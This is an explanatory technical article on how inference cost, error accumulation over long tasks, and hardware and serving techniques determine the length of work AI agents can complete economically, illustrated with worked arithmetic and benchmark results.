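# Inference efficiency and the length of useful work AI models can complete

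## How inference compute becomes a completed task

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its developer trains it once and can spread the cost of training over all later use. Running the trained model is called inference, and someone pays for that computation every time the model does any work. The cost is tiny for a short question, but it matters more now that people give models whole jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, describes engineering work that runs for days.

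AI models complete much longer tasks than they did a few years ago. Observers disagree about whether this is because the models have improved and inference has become cheaper, or because people spend more on each task. Both explanations could be partly right, and separating them requires defining a few terms and doing some arithmetic.

### Tokens, passes and prices

Before a model processes text, software converts the text into tokens, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token often stands for part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Each run of the input through the network, called a forward pass, usually produces one new token.

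A model reads an entire prompt in a single pass (*FlowSpec*, 2025), because the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It writes one token per pass, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Models that generate text by diffusion are an exception (*From Tokens to Layers*, 2025). A 10,000-token document with a one-token answer therefore takes one large pass, while a one-line question with a 10,000-token answer takes about ten thousand small ones. Reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, also take one pass each. To avoid repeating work, the system stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. Each writing step has to access that cache, which is why memory access limits writing while arithmetic limits reading, according to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*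 (2026).

Prices follow the same division. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million input tokens read from a cache. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also lists a separate charge for writing input to the cache, and it halves all these prices for batch processing. A single "price per token" is therefore an average that depends on a job's mix of reading, rereading and writing.

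### The agent loop

Most long tasks run through an agent, a model in a loop that chooses actions and sees their results. The software that runs the loop and supplies the tools is called a harness. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. The files the agent changed along the way are often more valuable than its closing message.

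Because the harness sends the whole history each time, the model's total input grows with the square of the number of steps. In a run of 100 model calls where each prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, the final prompt holds 200,000 tokens, but the 100 prompts together hold 10.1 million. Reading them would cost about $81 at Fable 5.2's full input price. If the system fetches every repeated token from the cache, the cost drops to about $3.60, excluding output and the charge for cache writes. Bolin explains that a cache hit requires the old prompt to be an exact prefix of the new one, so even listing the tools in a different order can force the system to process everything again.

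The history must also fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window before it finishes its task. Codex handles this by compaction. Once the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

### Cost per success

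An attempt can fail, so the cost of an attempt is not yet the cost of a completed task. The basic accounting is:

**expected cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ probability of success**

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) adapts this measure, which it calls "cost-of-pass", from the economics of production. The cost of an attempt is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. This cost is divided by the probability of success, *p*, because a buyer needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

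Suppose an attempt uses 2 million tokens at $1 per million and succeeds half the time. It costs $2, and a success costs $4. Now improve one term after another:

| Change | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 million | $1.00 | 50% | $4.00 |
| Halve the tokens | 1 million | $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 |
| Cut the price to a third | 1 million | $0.33 | 50% | $0.67 |
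| Raise the success rate | 1 million | $0.33 | 75% | $0.44 |

The gains multiply, so improvements of 2×, 3× and 1.5× together reduce the cost per success by a factor of nine, regardless of their order. Unlike the others, the gain from a higher success rate is limited, because raising the rate from 50% to 100% can only halve the cost.

The formula applies only if retries are independent and there is some way to recognise a success, and real tasks often meet neither condition fully. Independence fails most obviously when the success rate is an average over many tasks. A 50% success rate might mean that the agent solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, average spending per success is still $4, but no number of retries will complete the unsolved half.

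The averaged version can mislead badly, as data from Erol and colleagues show. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.0002 per problem and got 12.5% right, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $0.02 and got 77% right. Dividing average cost by average accuracy makes the small model look more than ten times cheaper per correct answer. Erol and colleagues instead apply the formula to each problem separately and substitute an expert's fee wherever the model's cost is higher, including every problem the model never solves. The average cost per problem is then $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with o3-mini, nearly all of it expert fees for problems the model could not solve.

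The other condition is being able to recognise a success, which also costs money. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. This cost about $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine entry, but the answers were useless to anyone who could not already tell which were right. Their main results leave out the cost of checking. In the example above, if a person must check every attempt at $3 per check, the cost per success falls from $10 to $4.44, so a ninefold improvement shrinks to a little over twofold. Cheap inference helps most where checking is also cheap, as with software that comes with automatic tests.

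Failed attempts may also cost more than successful ones, because a stuck agent tends to keep going until something stops it. In *COCO*, a framework for comparing numerical optimisation algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) account for failures by adding the length of all the failed runs to the length of the run that finally succeeds. Suppose that in the starting example successes take 1 million tokens and failures 3 million. The average attempt still takes 2 million tokens, and a success still costs $4. But if the harness stopped every run at 1.5 million tokens, the cost per success would fall to $2.50 with no change to the model. Hansen and colleagues warn that such results can depend heavily on the stopping rule.

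### Four kinds of improvement

A task can become cheaper because each token costs less or because the model uses fewer tokens. Better hardware, smaller models and more efficient serving lower the cost per token. The number of tokens falls when a model reasons more concisely or a harness stops resending material the model does not need. Tokens can become more expensive even as a model uses fewer of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. To score roughly 27%, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each of the newer model's tokens was nearly three times as expensive.

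Comparing models by list price can therefore mislead. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 scored better than Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness and at a lower total cost, even though its input and output prices were higher. It used 0.56 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.73 million for Sonnet. The harness also affected token use. With Kimi K3 in both, one harness used 56% fewer input tokens than another that called the model for every action and kept resending past interactions.

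A third kind of improvement is succeeding more often, and a fourth is being able to do a task at all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls these reliability and reach. A task is within a model's reach if at least two of five independent attempts solve it. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens those successful attempts use. The line between reach and reliability depends partly on how many attempts are run. A model that solves a task one time in ten on average has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five attempts, so the task would usually count as out of reach.

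When a model has no chance of completing a task, the cost per success is infinite, however cheap tokens are. Epoch AI notes that further training has let models do tasks their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference compute, and that these harder tasks often require more steps. The typical cost per task can therefore rise even as every older task gets cheaper, because people start to attempt longer ones. Researchers usually express the ability to complete longer tasks as a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

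### Three ways to report a result

Each model's performance can be drawn as a curve on a graph, with spending on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Hansen and colleagues observe that there are essentially two ways to take a measurement from such a graph: fix the budget and read off the score (a vertical cut), or fix the score and read off the spending needed to reach it (a horizontal cut). The remaining option is to publish the whole curve.

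Most evaluations of agents still reduce capability to one number, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that number hides how much compute the agent was free to spend. How much this can matter is visible even in small tests. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four openly available models under seven caps on the number of tokens they could write. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, two of the models scored as follows:

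| Cap on tokens written | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| 1,024 | 63.3% | 48.2% |
| 4,096 | 67.1% | 70.8% |

With a budget of 1,024 tokens, LLaMA scores 15 points higher than GPT-OSS, but with 4,096 it scores slightly lower, so their curves cross. LLaMA needs fewer tokens to reach 60%, since it does so within the 1,024-token budget and GPT-OSS does not. Only GPT-OSS reaches 70% in the tested range.

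The final gap in that table is too small to be statistically significant, but the leader clearly changed on an easier set of school mathematics problems, from LLaMA with 62.4% at 256 tokens to GPT-OSS with about 95% at 4,096. These results partly reflect brevity more than ability, because Guedes de Souza and Panisson marked any answer that reached the token cap as wrong. When they compared only the MATH-500 problems that all four models had finished under the largest cap, a third model, Qwen-3 32B, came first.

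Hansen and colleagues prefer to fix the score, because the result supports statements such as "seven times faster". Doubling a score has no comparable meaning, since nobody knows in advance how much harder the second half is. But some models never reach the fixed score, and the experiment then gives only a lower limit on the compute they need. A fixed score also favours whichever model reaches it with the least compute, even if that model can't score any higher.

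McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve. To build it, they find the token count at which the agent first submitted its best answer in each trajectory, then average over trajectories. This avoids choosing one budget, but running models far enough to see where the curve flattens is expensive, and the problem of recognising success remains. Their main curves give credit if any submission in a run was correct, even if the agent never learned which one. When they counted only the first or last submission from those runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

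Measuring efficiency in dollars instead of tokens can also change how models rank. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) counted a model as on the frontier if no rival was both more accurate and more efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when efficiency was measured in tokens, but for one when it was measured in dollars. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) likewise found that accuracy's relationship to tokens differed from its relationship to dollars on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, though GPT-5.3-Codex was the most efficient of the high-accuracy agents by either measure.

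## Mathematical models of error accumulation over long tasks

The formula for cost per success takes the probability of success as given. For a long task, that probability depends on how often the agent makes errors and what happens after each one.

### A constant chance of failure

In the simplest model, a task consists of *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to *s* is therefore:

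**steps = ln *s* ÷ ln *p***

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that benchmarks of short questions can hide this effect. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on these benchmarks, but it doubles the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of finishing.

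The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for higher reliability. Whatever the value of *p*, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Retrying the whole task is an inefficient remedy. With a 99% success rate per step, a 693-step task succeeds about once in 1,060 attempts, so one success takes about 730,000 steps of work.

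*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this model to data from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate as a function of that time. Ord replaced steps with minutes of human time and assumed a constant chance of failure in each minute. Each agent then has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

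The half-life model's fit was rough but reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From this, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord judged that his curves matched the data about as well as METR's, which have one more adjustable parameter, though he had not tested this formally.

However, the results departed from the constant-failure-rate model in a consistent direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. Human results differed from the model in a similar way. Humans completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed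 more than 20% of tasks of that length.

### Differences between tasks

Repeated runs of the same task give a sharper test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

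METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had the same failure rate per minute on every task, its chance of success would range from 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest. The chance that all six runs of a task would succeed or all six would fail would then be at most 7%, yet this happened on about two thirds of the tasks.

If failures came from random slips, repeated attempts at the same task would produce mixed results on almost every task. Uniform results suggest that something about the task itself usually determines the outcome, such as a required skill that the agent lacks. Longer tasks are more likely to contain at least one such obstacle, so the average success rate can fall smoothly with length even if no single task has a constant chance of failure per minute.

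The pattern is not peculiar to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on 228 METR tasks and found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous. They would have expected about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success and the runs were independent. (Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.)

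A time horizon therefore reflects both which tasks a model can complete and how consistently it completes them. Near GPT-5's horizon, retrying would help mainly on the one-third of tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that lets the failure rate change over time:

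**success rate at length *t* = exp(−(*t* ÷ λ)^κ)**

The scale λ sets how long the tasks can be, and the shape κ sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1, as in the half-life model, falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for humans. Values between roughly 0.63 and 0.82 reproduce the four- to sixfold gap that METR found between 80% and 50% horizons. Ord accepted Hamilton's result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

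The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts 99% success on tasks of about 1 minute 45 seconds. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 predicts that success rate only on tasks of about 6 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times longer. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

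Hamilton's fits do not establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% chance of failure per minute and the other half 0.2%. The average success rate is 79% at 10 minutes, 41% at 100 minutes and about 34% at 200 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the successes at the longer durations come from the easier half. If the rate did fall within each task, an agent that survived the first few hours of a long task would probably finish it.

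*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a METR-style curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. Zhao estimates that both runs succeeded more often than this for all five of the strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, which points to a rising failure rate. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five models that Zhao could test this way.

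That inference assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Zhao tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, using chains of arithmetic in which software could check every intermediate value. In a 24-step task, 697 of 800 runs got every step right, but only 573 did when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. These tasks involved no tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But METR's data record only whether a run completed the task, so they can't show whether the failure rate rises during long tasks or is higher throughout.

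Step-by-step records avoid this problem, and those available suggest that the error rate rises during a task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models, mostly from 2024, on four kinds of synthetic task. Of three candidate curves, *p*ⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so a good fit to *p*ⁿ is weak evidence that *p* is constant. The curve can also give poor forecasts. In a task that required following a hidden chain with tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over 8 links. A constant *p* implies 76% over 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

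### Repairing errors

The calculations so far treat every error as final, but an agent can run a test, notice an error and fix it. Suppose an agent goes wrong with a probability of 1% per step and, once off track, has a fixed chance in each step of noticing and repairing the damage. The chance that the work is correct at the end is then:

| Repair | After 69 steps | After 693 steps |
|---|---|---|
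| None | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% chance per step | 62% | 50% |
| 10% chance per step | 91% | 91% |
| 10% chance per step, but one error in ten is permanent | 86% | 49% |

If the agent can repair every error, the success rate levels off at *r* ÷ (*r* + *e*), where *r* is the chance of repair and *e* the chance of error. The last row is probably closer to real work, where an agent can rewrite a faulty function but can't unsend an email. With some errors permanent, the success rate still falls, but at about a tenth of its original speed. An agent that can undo nine errors in ten can therefore handle tasks about ten times longer, even if it makes just as many errors.

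How often models recover from errors depends on the model and the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often. Mittal's agents rarely recovered from errors.

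Trying to repair errors can also do harm. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether small code models did better by trying to repair their own failed program or by starting again without seeing it. Starting again worked better for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the two methods performed about equally at 7 billion. Putting a model's own failed attempt in the prompt lowered its score by 6.1 points, while adding a similar amount of correct code from other problems made no difference.

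### Errors that lead to more errors

A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To study it, they designed a long task that tested only execution. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the prompt supplied the plan and the knowledge, any failure was in carrying out the plan.

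All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically count as a new one. After an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history despite the context's length, but they too became less accurate when the history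 contained errors.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its context. The second is that the setup dropped the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Prompting models to check their earlier totals did not solve the problem.

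It is less clear which later models share this resistance. Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps stronger reasoning models could execute in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But a single turn contains no earlier answers, so this test provides little evidence about self-conditioning. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the faulty-history test on the frontier models of 2026. Zhao's results also suggest that reasoning does not fully prevent errors on long tasks, since Qwen3-8B did worse on the longer chains even with reasoning switched on.

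Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond running totals. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20–48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

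Showing the model only its most recent turns, which hides its earlier errors, helped in the running-total task. But *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that deleting the record of an error can backfire when its effects remain in the agent's environment. For instance, an agent that has written to the wrong file needs to know that it did so to fix the mistake.

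### Splitting and voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave the model almost no history. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system called the model separately for each move and gave it only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position.

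For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The vote then selects the right answer with probability:

**1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)**

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the success rate for the whole task. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the results are:

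| Lead required (*k*) | Error rate after voting | Steps at 50% success | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 670,000 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 4.1 |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the achievable length by about 99, so the lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Retrying the whole 693-step task until it succeeded would take about 730,000 steps. Voting with a lead of three takes about 2,100 calls and succeeds 99.9% of the time.

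The savings depend on splitting the task into small pieces. If one call handles many steps, two answers agree only when every step matches, so the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. At 99% accuracy per step, a million-step task would cost more than ten thousand times as much with 1,000 steps per call as with one.

Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without error, using a lead of three and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. They calculate that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake, because the price of a million calls makes up most of the total cost.

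The formula also assumes that errors are independent between samples, which was only approximately true. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such cases, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong far more often. Voting cannot correct a step where a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one, because more votes only make the error more certain, and one such step can ruin the whole task.

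On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, taking a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma 3 12B only slightly, and much less than letting the model reason step by step with a similar number of tokens. A likely reason is that all the samples shared the same long history, including its errors, whereas each call in the Hanoi system received only the current position.

Step-level voting suits tasks that can be divided in advance into small steps, where each step passes on a compact result and software can tell whether two answers agree. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions, but a short conventional program can also solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues concede. Much software and research work does not meet them, because two correct versions of a function rarely match word for word and deciding what the steps should be is often the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many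 important problems can be divided this finely.

Splitting a task into larger pieces may still give some of the benefit. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25–48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to that of an ordinary 24-step task. This approach requires a verified intermediate result, which automatic tests or a human reviewer can sometimes provide even where voting on every step is impractical.

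## Engineering measurements of the cost of each token

Agents can finish longer tasks by using more tokens to retry, vote and check their work, so the length of task worth attempting depends partly on the cost of each token. Much of that cost is for time on expensive chips, so engineers tend to report throughput, the number of tokens a chip produces per second. If throughput doubles and the chip costs the same to run, the cost of each token halves.

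### Why memory limits writing

To write a token, a chip has to move the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from its memory to its arithmetic units. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how much of the arithmetic capacity of NVIDIA's H100 chip this leaves unused. In the usual 16-bit format, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. When the chip writes for a single user, it therefore does about one operation for each byte it moves, although it could do about 295 in the same time, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

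Reading a prompt is much more efficient, because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

The need to move every weight also limits speed. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB. NVIDIA's newer B200 chip can move 8,000 GB per second, so it needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to move all the weights once. This limits the chip to about 57 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is.

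### The size of the key-value cache

The chip also has to read the key-value cache. In each attention layer, the model compares the new token with every earlier token to work out which ones matter. It needs two stored lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which it uses for the comparison, and a value, which holds the information it takes from that token if the match is strong. The size of the cache is:

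**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

For each token in its context, a model stores keys and values in every layer for each key-value head. The heads are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, so storing both keys and values takes 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 GB, and a million tokens would take up 328 GB, more than the combined memory of four H100s.

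For each new token, the chip usually reads the whole cache as well as the weights, so with 128,000 tokens of context, the limit on the B200 falls from 57 to 44 tokens per second. Attention also compares each token in a prompt with all the earlier ones, so the attention arithmetic needed to read a prompt from scratch grows with the square of its length.

Singh derived these figures from published specifications, but measurements show the same pattern. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, ran three small models on a chip with 16 GB of memory. The original LLaMA 7B used 512 KiB of cache per token and ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B used 56 KiB and held 64,000 tokens in 3.5 GiB, mainly because it has 4 key-value heads where LLaMA has 32. Text generation slowed as the cache grew, and the added time was about equal to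 the time needed to copy the cache.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one short list. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that this reduces the cache to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B.

### Batching and paged memory

Providers reduce the cost per token of moving weights by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it to compute the next token of every conversation in the batch. But each conversation has its own cache, so batching does little to reduce the cost of long contexts.

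By Singh's figures, a token in a long conversation can take about 18 times as much chip time as a token in a short one. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, so Llama-3-70B leaves 52 GB free, enough for about 159,000 tokens of cache. With one conversation of 128,000 tokens in that space, the chip can generate at most 44 tokens per second. It could instead hold 19 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. One pass would then take about 24 milliseconds and produce one token for each conversation, for a total of about 800 tokens per second.

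Batching slows each user down, though it need not affect quality. NVIDIA measured the trade-off between total output and speed per user in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its technical report on two open models. The test simulated agents that share a 51,200-token prompt and then work through 20 turns. Going from 64 to 128 simultaneous sessions raised one chip's output by 21%, from 4,729 to 5,728 tokens per second, but reduced each user's speed from 87 tokens per second to 49.

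The size of a batch also depends on how much memory is wasted. Singh cites earlier measurements in which software that reserved cache memory for each request in advance wasted 60–80% of it. Paged memory divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and assigns them as they are needed. This reduced the waste to less than 4%, so the same memory could hold 2.4 to 4.8 times as many tokens with no change to the output. Production systems now use paged memory by default, so it no longer offers new savings.

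A newer approach is to read prompts and write responses on separate chips, so that long prompts don't interrupt writing. NVIDIA replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on 11 of its Vera Rubin chips. Using seven only for reading and four only for writing raised output per chip by 10% and the typical user's speed by 61%, but the typical wait for the first token rose from 0.49 to 1.12 seconds.

### Reusing prefixes

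In the earlier example of an agent whose prompt grows by 2,000 tokens in each of 100 turns, 9.9 million of the 10.1 million input tokens are repeats. Prefix caching keeps the key-value cache between calls, so the system processes only the new tokens.

*Silent and Costly* (2026), which examines how developers misuse this feature, puts the price of cached input at roughly one-tenth of the standard price. The 9.9 million repeats then cost as much as 990,000 fresh tokens, and the whole input bill equals about 1.2 million fresh tokens. Small changes to the run can make a large difference:

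| Run | Tokens sent | Cost, in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 turns, no caching | 10.1 million | 10.1 million |
| 100 turns, every repeat cached | 10.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 100 turns, cache lost every tenth turn | 10.1 million | 2.2 million |
| 200 turns, every repeat cached | 40.2 million | 4.4 million |

Losing the cache once every ten turns nearly doubles the cost. Even with perfect caching, a run with twice as many turns costs 3.7 times as much. The number of repeated tokens grows with the square of the number of turns unless compaction or another method shortens the history.

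*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41–80% in a test of 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The ideal 100-turn run saves 88%, but that figure leaves out output tokens, which prefix caching does not make cheaper.

Exact reuse does not reduce quality, since the model works from the same stored numbers it would otherwise recompute. But a 200,000-token history takes up 66 GB with Llama-3-70B, and it must be stored while the agent waits for a test to finish. Providers can move it to ordinary computer memory or to disk, but Singh puts the usual connection at about 64 GB per second, around one-fiftieth of the speed of an H100's memory, so fetching the history would take about a second.

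### Speculative decoding

Because a chip has spare arithmetic capacity during text generation, it can check several tokens in little more time than it takes to produce one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, then adds one token from the main model. Standard versions of the check leave the main model's output probabilities unchanged, so quality should not drop.

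If each drafted token passes with probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens gives on average:

**tokens per pass = (1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − *a*)**

With *a* at 80%, a draft of five tokens gives about 3.7 tokens per pass. Even an endless draft would give only five.

Many developers now use multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module in the model drafts tokens. With drafts of seven tokens, Nemotron 3.5 Super, the larger of NVIDIA's two models, produced an average of 4.6 tokens per pass. The gain in throughput is smaller, because drafting takes time and a chip serving many users has less spare arithmetic capacity. With 128 simultaneous sessions, drafting four tokens instead of one raised output by 18%. With 64 sessions, going from five drafted tokens to seven made almost no difference.

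Drafting helps most with predictable text. NVIDIA also trained a separate drafter, which produced 5.7 tokens per pass on coding prompts and 3.9 on role-play. But its training examples were at most 8,192 tokens long, and it did much worse on longer inputs unless its input was limited to the most recent 8,192 tokens. Nearly all the test prompts were shorter than that, so these figures are weak evidence of how well drafting works late in a long agent run.

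### Mixture-of-experts layers

Besides attention, each pass runs feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and usually contain most of a large model's weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides these layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion for any one token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token.

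The main saving is in arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, takes about 250 billion operations per token. Training Llama-3.1-405B, which uses all its weights for every token, takes 2,448 billion. The ratio should be similar for inference, because both models need proportionally less arithmetic per token than in training.

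The saving in memory traffic is smaller when the batch is large, because different tokens use different experts. If Kimi K3 routed tokens to experts at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 68% of the experts in a layer, and the chips would have to read all their weights. All the experts also have to stay in memory, which usually takes many chips, so data has to travel between chips in every layer.

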